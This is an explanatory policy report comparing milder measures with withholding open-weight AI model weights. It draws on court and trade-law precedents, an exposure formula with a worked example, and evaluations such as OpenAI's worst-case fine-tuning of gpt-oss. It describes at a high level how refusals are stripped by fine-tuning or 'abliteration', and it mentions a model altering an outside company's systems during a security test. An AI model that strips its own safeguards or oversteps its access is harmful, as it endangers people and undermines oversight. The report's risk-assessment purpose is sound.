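# Alternatives to withholding open-weight AI models: how well licences, notices, patches and staged access work, and how to test them

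## Open weights, withholding and the milder measures

The AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful outputs. A large model has billions of them, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Most people talk to GPT or Claude through an app and never have the file itself, as Scientific American notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it.

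Many people call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Most developers publish the weights but keep the training data and pipeline private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since anyone with the weights can use the model's capabilities.

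### What a downloader can do

The simplest use is to run the model privately, on a machine the developer cannot monitor. A downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, to change its behaviour. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Compression stores the weights less precisely, or drops some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A model made in any of these ways is a derivative. Its maker can upload it under a new name for others to download and modify again.

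Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which a downloader can change. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid it, and in which the model itself wrote those examples when prompted. Another method, "abliteration", edits the refusals out. It works because refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal activity, a finding that the AI lab Thinking Machines cites in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", CBS News reports. That count doesn't show how many people run them, or why, but someone who wants a model without refusals seldom has to make one. A downloader can also leave out any separate filters that screen prompts and answers.

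Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the direct risk from them comes mostly from well-resourced actors. They sort users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. But one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download.

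Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish later. Once the weights are public, copies sit on machines that the developer does not control and often cannot identify, so deleting the original download page only stops downloads from that page. A company that hosts its own model can cut off an abusive account, add a safeguard for every user at once, or switch the model off. With open weights, a fix reaches only the copies whose operators choose to install it.

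### Withholding and its alternatives

Withholding means not publishing a model's weights, whether by the developer's choice or because a law requires it. The developer may still sell access to the model through a hosted service. A less restrictive alternative pursues the same protective aim while leaving more freedom to publish and use the model. The law has its own tests for when such an alternative should prevail. The main alternatives differ in who acts, when, and how much they require of the user.

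| Measure | Who applies it | When it acts | Whom it reaches | Does it need the user's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Developer, or government by law | Before any copy leaves the developer | Everyone outside the developer | No |
| Licence terms | Developer | At download and afterwards | Downloaders, and users of derivatives if the terms carry over | Yes, unless someone enforces them |
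| Notice | Developer, hosting site or public body | Mostly after release | Users and deployers who see it | Yes |
| Patch | Developer or third party | After release | Operators who install it | Yes |
| Removal | Hosting site | After release | People who do not yet have a copy | No, but it needs the site's |
| Staged release | Developer | Before the weights are public | Widening groups of users | No, until the last stage |
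| Managed access | Provider | Before and during use | Approved users; it excludes the rest | No on a hosted service; partly after a controlled download |

Licence terms are conditions that the developer attaches to the download. They can include use restrictions, which forbid stated uses such as weapons development or surveillance. A use restriction works when users obey it, or when the developer can find violators and take them to court.

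A notice tells users or deployers about a risk, a defect, a duty or a newer version. It doesn't restrain them, so its effect depends entirely on how they respond. With open weights, the sender may not know who the recipients are.

A patch is a set of changed or replacement weights, or an added safeguard, meant to correct a model already in circulation. The developer publishes it, but the old version keeps working, and each operator decides whether to install the patch. A patch's uptake is the share of running copies that have it installed.

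Hosting sites can delete a harmful model or derivative on their own initiative or at someone's request. Deletion makes the file harder to find but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, with a check at each step, before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with hosted use by a limited group and widens to monitored use by the public. Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines, can come in between. The provider can monitor use and restrict or revoke access throughout, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The benefits of a staged release are therefore extra time for defenders to prepare and information for the developer about what people try to do with the model.

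Managed access, which has no such end point, lets the provider approve users and hold them to conditions. On a hosted service, the provider can enforce these conditions by closing a user's account. A controlled download is weaker because the approved user holds a copy of the model, so the provider must rely largely on contract terms and on knowing who has the file.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data changes what the weights contain but doesn't determine who receives them, so a developer can combine it with any option in the table. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences available, though a user can still supply the missing information through documents or search tools.

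### Careless users and determined misusers

Several of these measures require the user to act, so their value depends on the user. A careless user means no harm, and might be a hospital running an outdated version or a start-up that unknowingly weakens the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ordinary data, an effect for which Tse and colleagues cite experimental evidence. Such a user may well follow a licence, and may install a patch once told about it.

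A determined misuser wants the dangerous capability, so a licence clause against weapons development will not stop them. They can use a notice that an old version lacks a safeguard to identify which version to keep, and they have every reason to avoid a patch that restores refusals. Only measures that work without the user's consent can directly constrain them, and removing the model affects only misusers who don't already have a copy.

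The line depends on intent rather than skill, and some people are close to it. Tse and colleagues think that even safeguards anyone can switch off help deter unsophisticated actors. That seems plausible for people who would misuse a model only if it took no effort. We would need data to know how many would-be misusers are like that, and the number probably differs between harassment and bioweapons.

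The distinction also changes how to read compliance figures. If 90 of the 100 organisations running a defective model install the patch, but the three that intend harm do not, the patch has done nothing against deliberate misuse. The same 90 per cent uptake might be an excellent result against accidents.

### What withholding costs

Withholding a model's weights gives up several benefits. Some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights, and that access also lets outside auditors check a developer's claims more closely. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, the company investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on advanced closed ones misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack,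 CBS News reports. Managed access for vetted defenders might have met the same need. Open models can also lower prices and support competition. The neobank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a ban on such models would fall hardest on British firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees. The size of the loss varies by model, however. In 2025 a reader replying to the forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones, though another reader expected them to move to bigger models. If the first reader was right, withholding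 only the most capable models would harm safety research less than the general case for openness suggests.

### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments intensified when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese labs it accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

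On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as strong as the advanced AI attackers already use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for products a maker can recall, but harder to defend for a release that nobody can undo, because copies will already be in circulation by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

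Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its site that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing against cyber or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, along with tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

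Amodei's main disagreement with the signatories is over who gains from wide access. They expect defenders to gain, but he thinks attackers are at least as likely to. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both sides could be right in different fields. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

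Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and says Anthropic's statement offers no answer to this beyond inviting readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Both sides also have commercial motives. Closed labs stand to gain from scrutiny of open models, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications that become more valuable when models are cheap.

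Few people openly campaign to end the release of the most capable models, though some hold views that point that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He notes that they cannot have a kill switch, the emergency shutdown that a bill in Congress would require of large hosted models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability altogether, which would leave no new dangerous models to publish. The 2025 forum essay argues that open release probably becomes harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Below that level, its author expects open models that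 help amateurs make bioweapons to cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year, though this figure is very uncertain. He still advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such models, because he thinks the gains for safety research and public awareness are probably larger.

Astral Codex Ten also argues against a fight now, saying that governments will act after the first serious incident. They may well, but a ban passed then would stop the next release without recalling the model that caused the incident.

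Other proposals fall between these camps and would match openness to the evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends release tiers based on assessed risk. Tse and colleagues would suspend release of models that cross set danger thresholds and use staged or restricted access for those in the band below, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines, which publishes its own open-weight models, wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

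## Setting the standard an alternative must meet

The claim that a licence or a patch works "as well as" withholding can mean that it protects equally well, or nearly so, or only that nobody has shown it to be worse. Courts have dealt with this ambiguity for decades, because people who object to a restriction usually argue that a milder rule would do. None of the leading cases concerned AI, and the American ones bind only governments, so a developer needs no court's approval to keep its own weights private. But the judges had to decide what counts as protecting equally well and who loses when the evidence is poor, and an assessor of AI measures has to decide the same things.

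### Three American cases about children and pornography

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that regulates speech because of its subject or message, which means the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They typically apply a looser test, intermediate scrutiny, to laws that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech.

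The usual wording of the strict test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). Congress had made it a crime to send "indecent" material online to anyone under 18. Most senders had no workable way to check ages, so the law in effect kept them from sending it to adults too. The Court held that such a burden on adults' speech is unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective". The government had to explain why the alternatives would be less effective, and it had not.

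The Court treated unproven technology differently depending on who relied on it. It cited a finding that reasonably effective software for parents would soon be widely available. But when the government argued that publishers could escape liability by labelling their pages for screening software, the Court refused to rely on software that did not yet exist. The difference follows from the burden of proof, because the side that has to prove its case cannot rely on technology that is only promised.

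*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000; full text on FindLaw) is closer to the choice between withholding weights and relying on a voluntary measure. Cable companies scrambled adult channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through. Section 505 of a 1996 law required operators to scramble the channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, so most operators (69 per cent in one survey) showed the channels only at night. This was a large restriction, because 30 to 50 per cent of households' adult viewing had taken place before 10 p.m.

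The alternative was already law under section 504, which let any subscriber ask the operator to block a channel completely, free of charge. For 14 months, while a court order suspended section 505, this was the only federal rule in force, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers asked for blocking.

The government took this as proof that the alternative had failed. The trial court saw three possible explanations: blocking might not work well, subscribers might not have heard of it, or stray signals might not be much of a problem. Only the first would justify section 505. The court found the evidence equally consistent with ineffective blocking and with stray signals being a minor problem, and could not tell whether operators had given subscribers enough notice. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court agreed that the government's evidence was at best evenly balanced with the evidence against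 it, and held that an even balance must be resolved in favour of free expression.

The trial court had described what proper publicity would involve, such as inserts in monthly bills and advertisements on other channels. The government complained that this meant comparing section 505 with a hypothetical, improved section 504. Justice Kennedy answered for the majority that the government had to prove better publicity would not help enough, and that the trial court did not have to predict how much it would help. The government had not measured the original problem either. Its expert estimated that stray signals could reach 39 million homes with 29.5 million children, but no one had surveyed how many they did reach. Section 505 also had gaps, because children could still watch after 10 p.m., whereas a channel blocked under section 504 stayed blocked all day.

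Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the government had proved enough. He listed what a parent had to do: learn of the right to block, discover that a child was watching, get through to the cable company, wait for a device, and ask again if it failed. Publicity helps mainly with the first step. He also pointed out that if more than 6 per cent of subscribers asked for blocking, the cost would force Playboy off the air, so a widely used section 504 might restrict speech more than section 505 did.

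The two justices also disagreed about the law's purpose. Kennedy thought it was meant to support parents who wanted channels blocked, and blocking on request serves those parents well. He did not think the government's interest in overriding informed parents was strong enough to justify the restriction. Breyer thought the law was meant to protect children whose parents were absent, unaware or slow to act, and blocking on request does nothing for those children. Each justice's argument about effectiveness is good if one accepts his view of the purpose.

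*Playboy* shows the risk of reading too much into low uptake. If few people install a safety patch that few have heard of, we learn little about what a well-publicised patch would achieve. But the parents who had to ask for blocking wanted the protection, whereas a determined misuser does not want the patch.

Congress tried again with a law that threatened commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. Sites could defend themselves by showing that they had restricted minors' access, for example by requiring a credit card. Opponents proposed filtering software on families' own computers instead. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), everyone accepted that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority still kept the law on hold, because the government had pointed out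 these flaws without showing that filters were less effective than the law.

The majority compared filters with the law as it would work in practice. One witness estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from overseas, which a filter could block but the law did not reach. American sites could move abroad, and some minors had credit cards. A commission set up by Congress scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness, depending on where they ran, and credit-card checks at 5.5. An assessor should also judge withholding by how it would work in practice. If foreign developers publish similar models, withholding protects less than it seems to, and a licence can match it by achieving less.

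Breyer, dissenting again, objected that filters were already on sale, so relying on them meant leaving things as they were. The majority replied that Congress could promote their development and use. That reply is fair only if someone does promote them, so a proposal for a milder AI measure should say who will run it and pay for it. The Court also wanted new evidence, because the trial court's findings were five years old and the number of internet hosts had since grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. After a full trial, the lower courts struck the law down permanently.

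### The looser American test

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. It does not have to choose the least restrictive means of serving that interest, but it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Governments can still lose, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), when the Supreme Court unanimously struck down its law barring most people from standing within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. The state could have prosecuted people who blocked the doors or copied narrower laws from elsewhere, but it had not seriously tried these options. The Court required the state to show that such measures would fail, not just that a fixed zone was easier to police.

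The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred the video app from the American market unless it left Chinese control, to prevent China from collecting data on its 170 million American users. TikTok and its users proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a negotiated security agreement instead. The Court held that a content-neutral law does not fail merely because a milder rule would serve the government's interest adequately. It also deferred substantially to Congress's predictions about what China might do, whereas the government in *Playboy* had lost for lack of evidence.

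Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the looser test applied, and he considered the alternatives himself. Warning users would not protect people who had never joined TikTok but whose details were in a user's contact list. Criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would do little to deter China, and the software was so large and complex that investigators might never detect a violation. His reasoning fits open weights better than *Playboy* does, because most victims of a misused model would not be its users and so could not protect themselves by heeding a notice. Gorsuch admitted that the ban might also fail, since a determined adversary could switch to another app.

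Later that year the Court applied the looser test to online pornography. Texas requires websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors are adults. The trial judge had blocked the law partly because he saw "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children (Tech Policy Press, *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*). The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* by a vote of 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). Justice Thomas wrote that the law burdened adults only incidentally, and that *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft* had all concerned outright bans. The existence of a less restrictive method could therefore no longer decide the case.

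The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the Court for testing burdens and bans differently. The criticism has some basis, since the *Playboy* majority had called the distinction a matter of degree. If the Court keeps testing them differently, and if weights count as speech, a government might find it easier to defend a rule that lets vetted users download a model than a ban on publishing it. The parallel is loose, however, because the Court in *Paxton* relied on the states' long-standing power to keep sexually explicit material from minors, and weights have no comparable history.

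### European and trade law

Under European Union law, a restriction must suit its aim, be necessary, and not cause disadvantages out of proportion to its benefits. A restriction is unnecessary if a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. A member state that restricts trade must support the restriction with evidence. But in *Commission v Italy* (2009), a case about motorcycles towing trailers, the Court of Justice held that a state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well. EU judges are more lenient towards the EU's own legislation, and usually intervene only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

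As in *Playboy*, the aim was decisive in the dispute over Scotland's minimum price for alcohol. The Scotch Whisky Association argued that higher taxes would restrict trade less. The Court of Justice seemed to agree in 2015 but left the final decision to the British courts, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price. Scotland was mainly concerned about people who drank cheap alcohol in harmful amounts. A tax would have targeted them less well and charged moderate drinkers more.

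Under World Trade Organization law, a country may restrict imports when this is necessary to protect health. A country that complains must name an alternative, and the restricting country must then show that the alternative is not "reasonably available" or would not achieve the level of protection the restricting country has chosen. An alternative does not qualify if it exists only in theory, or if it brings prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

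The best-known example is *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones. Discarded tyres collect water where dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. The European Communities said Brazil should instead collect and dispose of its old tyres better. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary, because landfill, stockpiling and incineration had risks or costs of their own. Brazil already used some of the proposed measures alongside the ban, so relying on them alone would have weakened its policy. Brazil still lost, because it applied the ban inconsistently. It exempted retreads from its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, and its courts let in large numbers of used tyres.

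Disposing of tyres after import is rather like patching a model after release, because both manage a hazard that a ban would have kept out. The point about complementary measures also applies to filtering training data. Filtering can accompany either publication or withholding, so the fair comparison is between publishing and withholding a model trained on filtered data.

| Test | Who must prove what | How much lost protection it tolerates |
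|---|---|---|
| US strict scrutiny (*Reno*, *Playboy*, *Ashcroft*) | The government must prove that each plausible alternative is less effective | None in principle; in practice, any loss that the government cannot prove |
| US intermediate scrutiny (*McCullen*, *TikTok*, *Paxton*) | The government must show that it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary; it may not ignore alternatives that have worked elsewhere | Little or none; the government can sometimes reject even an adequate alternative |
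| EU necessity | The restricting state must give evidence, but need not rule out every conceivable alternative | None at the necessity stage; some if the restriction's costs are out of proportion |
| WTO necessity | The complaining country names an alternative; the restricting country shows why it is unavailable or inadequate | None, measured against the level of protection the restricting country chose |

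As written, then, the tests allow almost no loss of protection, and much of the practical difference between them is in who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be. An empirical comparison cannot use a standard of zero loss, because no study can prove that two measures protect exactly equally. A study can show only that any difference is probably smaller than some amount. Medical researchers set that amount before they run a non-inferiority test, and an assessor of AI measures has to do the same.

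### Whether weights count as speech

The legal test for an American ban on publishing weights would depend on whether weights count as speech, which the courts have not settled. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government once treated as a munition that needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but stressed that much software is not expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the case never reached a final ruling.

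In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but favoured intermediate scrutiny because code also performs functions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

Weights fit these precedents awkwardly, because training produces them and nobody can read ideas off billions of numbers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received several arguments on this point for a 2024 report. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the report's section on policy options, quotes the Abundance Institute's comparison of weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The institute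 thinks that people who publish weights have a protected interest in doing so. NTIA also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is any general First Amendment right to distribute them.

The object-code comparison seems weak insofar as it relies on Bernstein's case, because that panel cared about what human readers could learn. Researchers who publish weights so that colleagues can study them have a stronger speech claim. Even so, a government would probably argue that it was regulating a dangerous function and ask for intermediate scrutiny. If weights are not speech, a ban would need only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. A law aimed at what a model tells people, such as information about pathogens, would be more likely to face strict scrutiny.

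That would be a serious obstacle, but the government might overcome it. The *Paxton* majority counted only one speech restriction that the Court had subjected to strict scrutiny and upheld, a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups. In that case the Court deferred to the executive on national security, and a government defending a ban on dangerous weights would ask for the same deference.

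### How the US government has weighed the choice

The NTIA report, commissioned by President Biden's executive order, compared three options: restricting the weights of the most capable models, monitoring those models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and building that capacity. The agency thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

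NTIA thought restriction might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival states. But it also expected restriction to hinder outside scrutiny and safety research, and to push investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing comparable models, the risk would remain whatever the United States did. A badly drawn threshold could also miss harmful uses. People were already making sexual abuse imagery with models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which the agency's "dual-use" category began.

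The evidence on biology was also sparse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools would help someone design a weapon. Monitoring offered a way to gather more evidence before deciding, but NTIA admitted that it would be expensive, would burden smaller companies, and might use up money without reducing the risks much.

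In effect, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who would restrict open weights, much as the Supreme Court had put it on the government in *Playboy*. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but monitoring protects people only if it leads to action in time, and nobody can take back weights once they are published.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In May his administration dropped a Biden-era export rule that would have covered the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight development. The government became more willing to intervene in 2026, but its strongest known step applied to hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce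 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

The administration's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. The apparent exemption is odd because the government has acted against models that their developer could still switch off, which is impossible once weights are public. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly.

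MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail their reviews. He answers the common objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies by arguing that American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud services most users depend on, and that bans on guns and child pornography are useful despite imperfect enforcement. His argument is convincing for casual users, who would find a banned model harder to obtain. It is weaker for organised attackers. He concedes that services outside American jurisdiction are the main gap, and hopes cooperation with China can narrow it.

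### What an assessor should write down first

An assessor should choose and record the aim, the restrictive option, the tolerated loss and the burden of proof before looking at the results. Otherwise, they will be tempted to set a standard that their preferred measure meets.

The aim should specify the people concerned, the harm and the period. "Reducing biological risk" is too vague. A more precise aim would be "For the next two years, keep people without specialist training from getting practical help with a pathogen from this model." A notice would be nearly useless for that aim, but it might work very well for stopping hospitals from running a version with a known defect. Each aim therefore needs its own comparison.

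The assessor also needs to describe withholding precisely. It might last three months or indefinitely, and the developer might keep selling hosted access throughout. Thieves might steal the weights, or a competitor might publish a similar model in the meantime. The assessor should compare the alternative with withholding as it would actually work, including these limits, which is the approach the majority took in *Ashcroft*.

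The tolerated loss is a number in the same units as the aim, such as how many more untrained people may obtain that help before the alternative counts as worse. The assessor must choose this number rather than derive it from data, because it expresses how much protection they would give up for the benefits of openness. Most people would accept a larger loss for spam than for pandemics. Anyone who wants a tolerance of zero should say so, since no study could then show that an alternative is good enough.

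The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for new models. In that case, American courts normally strike down a content-based restriction on speech, because judges distrust governments that decide what people may say or read. Congress could still write a better law after the Court struck down section 505, but a mistaken release of weights can't be undone. This difference is a strong reason to make the supporters of release prove that their alternative works when the risk is mass casualties. The speech-law rule seems the better default for minor or easily reversed harms.

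The WTO's division of labour would help in both cases. Whoever wants to publish the weights would describe an alternative in enough detail to test, and whoever wants to withhold them would specify where it falls short. The decision should also expire on a fixed date. Otherwise, a burden of proof that nobody can meet would block publication permanently. The Supreme Court considered five-year-old findings too old for judging internet filters, and evidence about AI models may go out of date within months.

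## Measuring exposure and what withholding prevents

An alternative only has to match the protection that withholding provides in practice, which is rarely complete. An assessor therefore needs to estimate that protection before judging any licence, notice or patch.

### The exposure formula

Exposure is how far people who could do harm can use a hazardous capability. To estimate it, an assessor sorts those people into classes, multiplies four numbers for each class, and adds up the results:

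Exposure = Σ (N × p × c × t)

N is the number of actors in the class, and p is the chance that a given actor obtains a usable copy of the model. The variable c is the capability the model adds beyond the best substitute, measured here as the extra share of a harmful project that the actor can complete, and t is the number of months the advantage lasts. One unit of exposure is therefore one actor who gains the whole capability for one month. The assessor calculates exposure under publication and under withholding, and the difference is what withholding prevents.

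Anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. The file for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few individuals own such equipment, but many companies host open models and rent them out cheaply. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. So the size of the file prevents less misuse than it seems to, although these companies can at least keep records and close accounts.

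Actors belong in different classes when their p or c differs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes sorting them by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang wants developers to write down their assumptions about actors before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer can dismiss the worrying actors as unrealistic after seeing the results.

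The formula measures exposure rather than harm. Tse and colleagues analyse risk along four dimensions, and the formula roughly covers three of them (the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the model's capability). It omits the fourth, societal resilience, which is how well people can withstand an attack. It also omits severity, so exposure to spam can't meaningfully be added to exposure to pathogens. And it treats capability as linear, although a weapon that is 80 per cent finished may harm no one. If a project needs every step to succeed, c should be the added chance of finishing it.

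### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model, and the assessor looks 12 months ahead.

| Class | N | p | c | Exposure per month | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without training | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20 | 240 |
| Skilled individuals | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 60 |
| Organised groups | 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
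| Total | | | | 25.45 | 305.4 |

Suppose that if the developer withholds the weights, only the organised groups could get them, by theft, with a probability of 0.10. Exposure is then 10 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 12, or 0.6 units. Withholding prevents 304.8 units of exposure.

If another company publishes an equally capable model after four months, c is zero from then on, because anyone who wants the capability can get it elsewhere. Publishing creates 101.8 units of exposure and withholding leaves 0.2, so withholding prevents 101.6 units, a third as much as before. If the other company's model closes only half the capability gap, withholding prevents 203.2 units.

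The substitute also changes how an alternative compares with withholding. For example, a staged release might publish the weights after three months. Assuming for simplicity that nobody misuses the hosted version before then, the release permits nine months of exposure (about 229 units) if there is no substitute, but only one month (about 25 units) if a substitute appears at month four.

The total is just as sensitive to the estimated number of actors. If there are 100 untrained actors instead of 1,000, the first total falls from 305.4 to 89.4. An assessor will usually know c far better than N, because a laboratory can test a model but nobody has a list of would-be attackers.

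### Marginal risk

The c in the formula measures marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the danger that people could already cause with other tools. Zhang traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. It helps people avoid a common mistake in arguments about open models, which is to show that a model gives dangerous advice without checking whether a search engine or last year's model gives the same advice.

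Zhang also notes that marginal risk can mislead, because assessors have trouble agreeing on the baseline. Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that lets an untrained person complete three percentage points more of a harmful project than the previous model did. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have added 30 points. Assessors can guard against this by also measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date.

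Measuring c for an open model requires testing what the model can do after someone has modified it. Developers have mostly tested the version they release, with its refusals intact, which reveals little about what a determined misuser could do. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing tests suit closed models and overlook the distinct risks of open ones. They set four criteria and reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Assessors therefore have to estimate c for nearly every open model from tests that were not designed to measure it.

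### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to measure marginal risk. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

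In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company took the attacker's role. They assumed the attacker was an expert team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They first trained the model not to refuse requests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist data sets, including one that required finding errors planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

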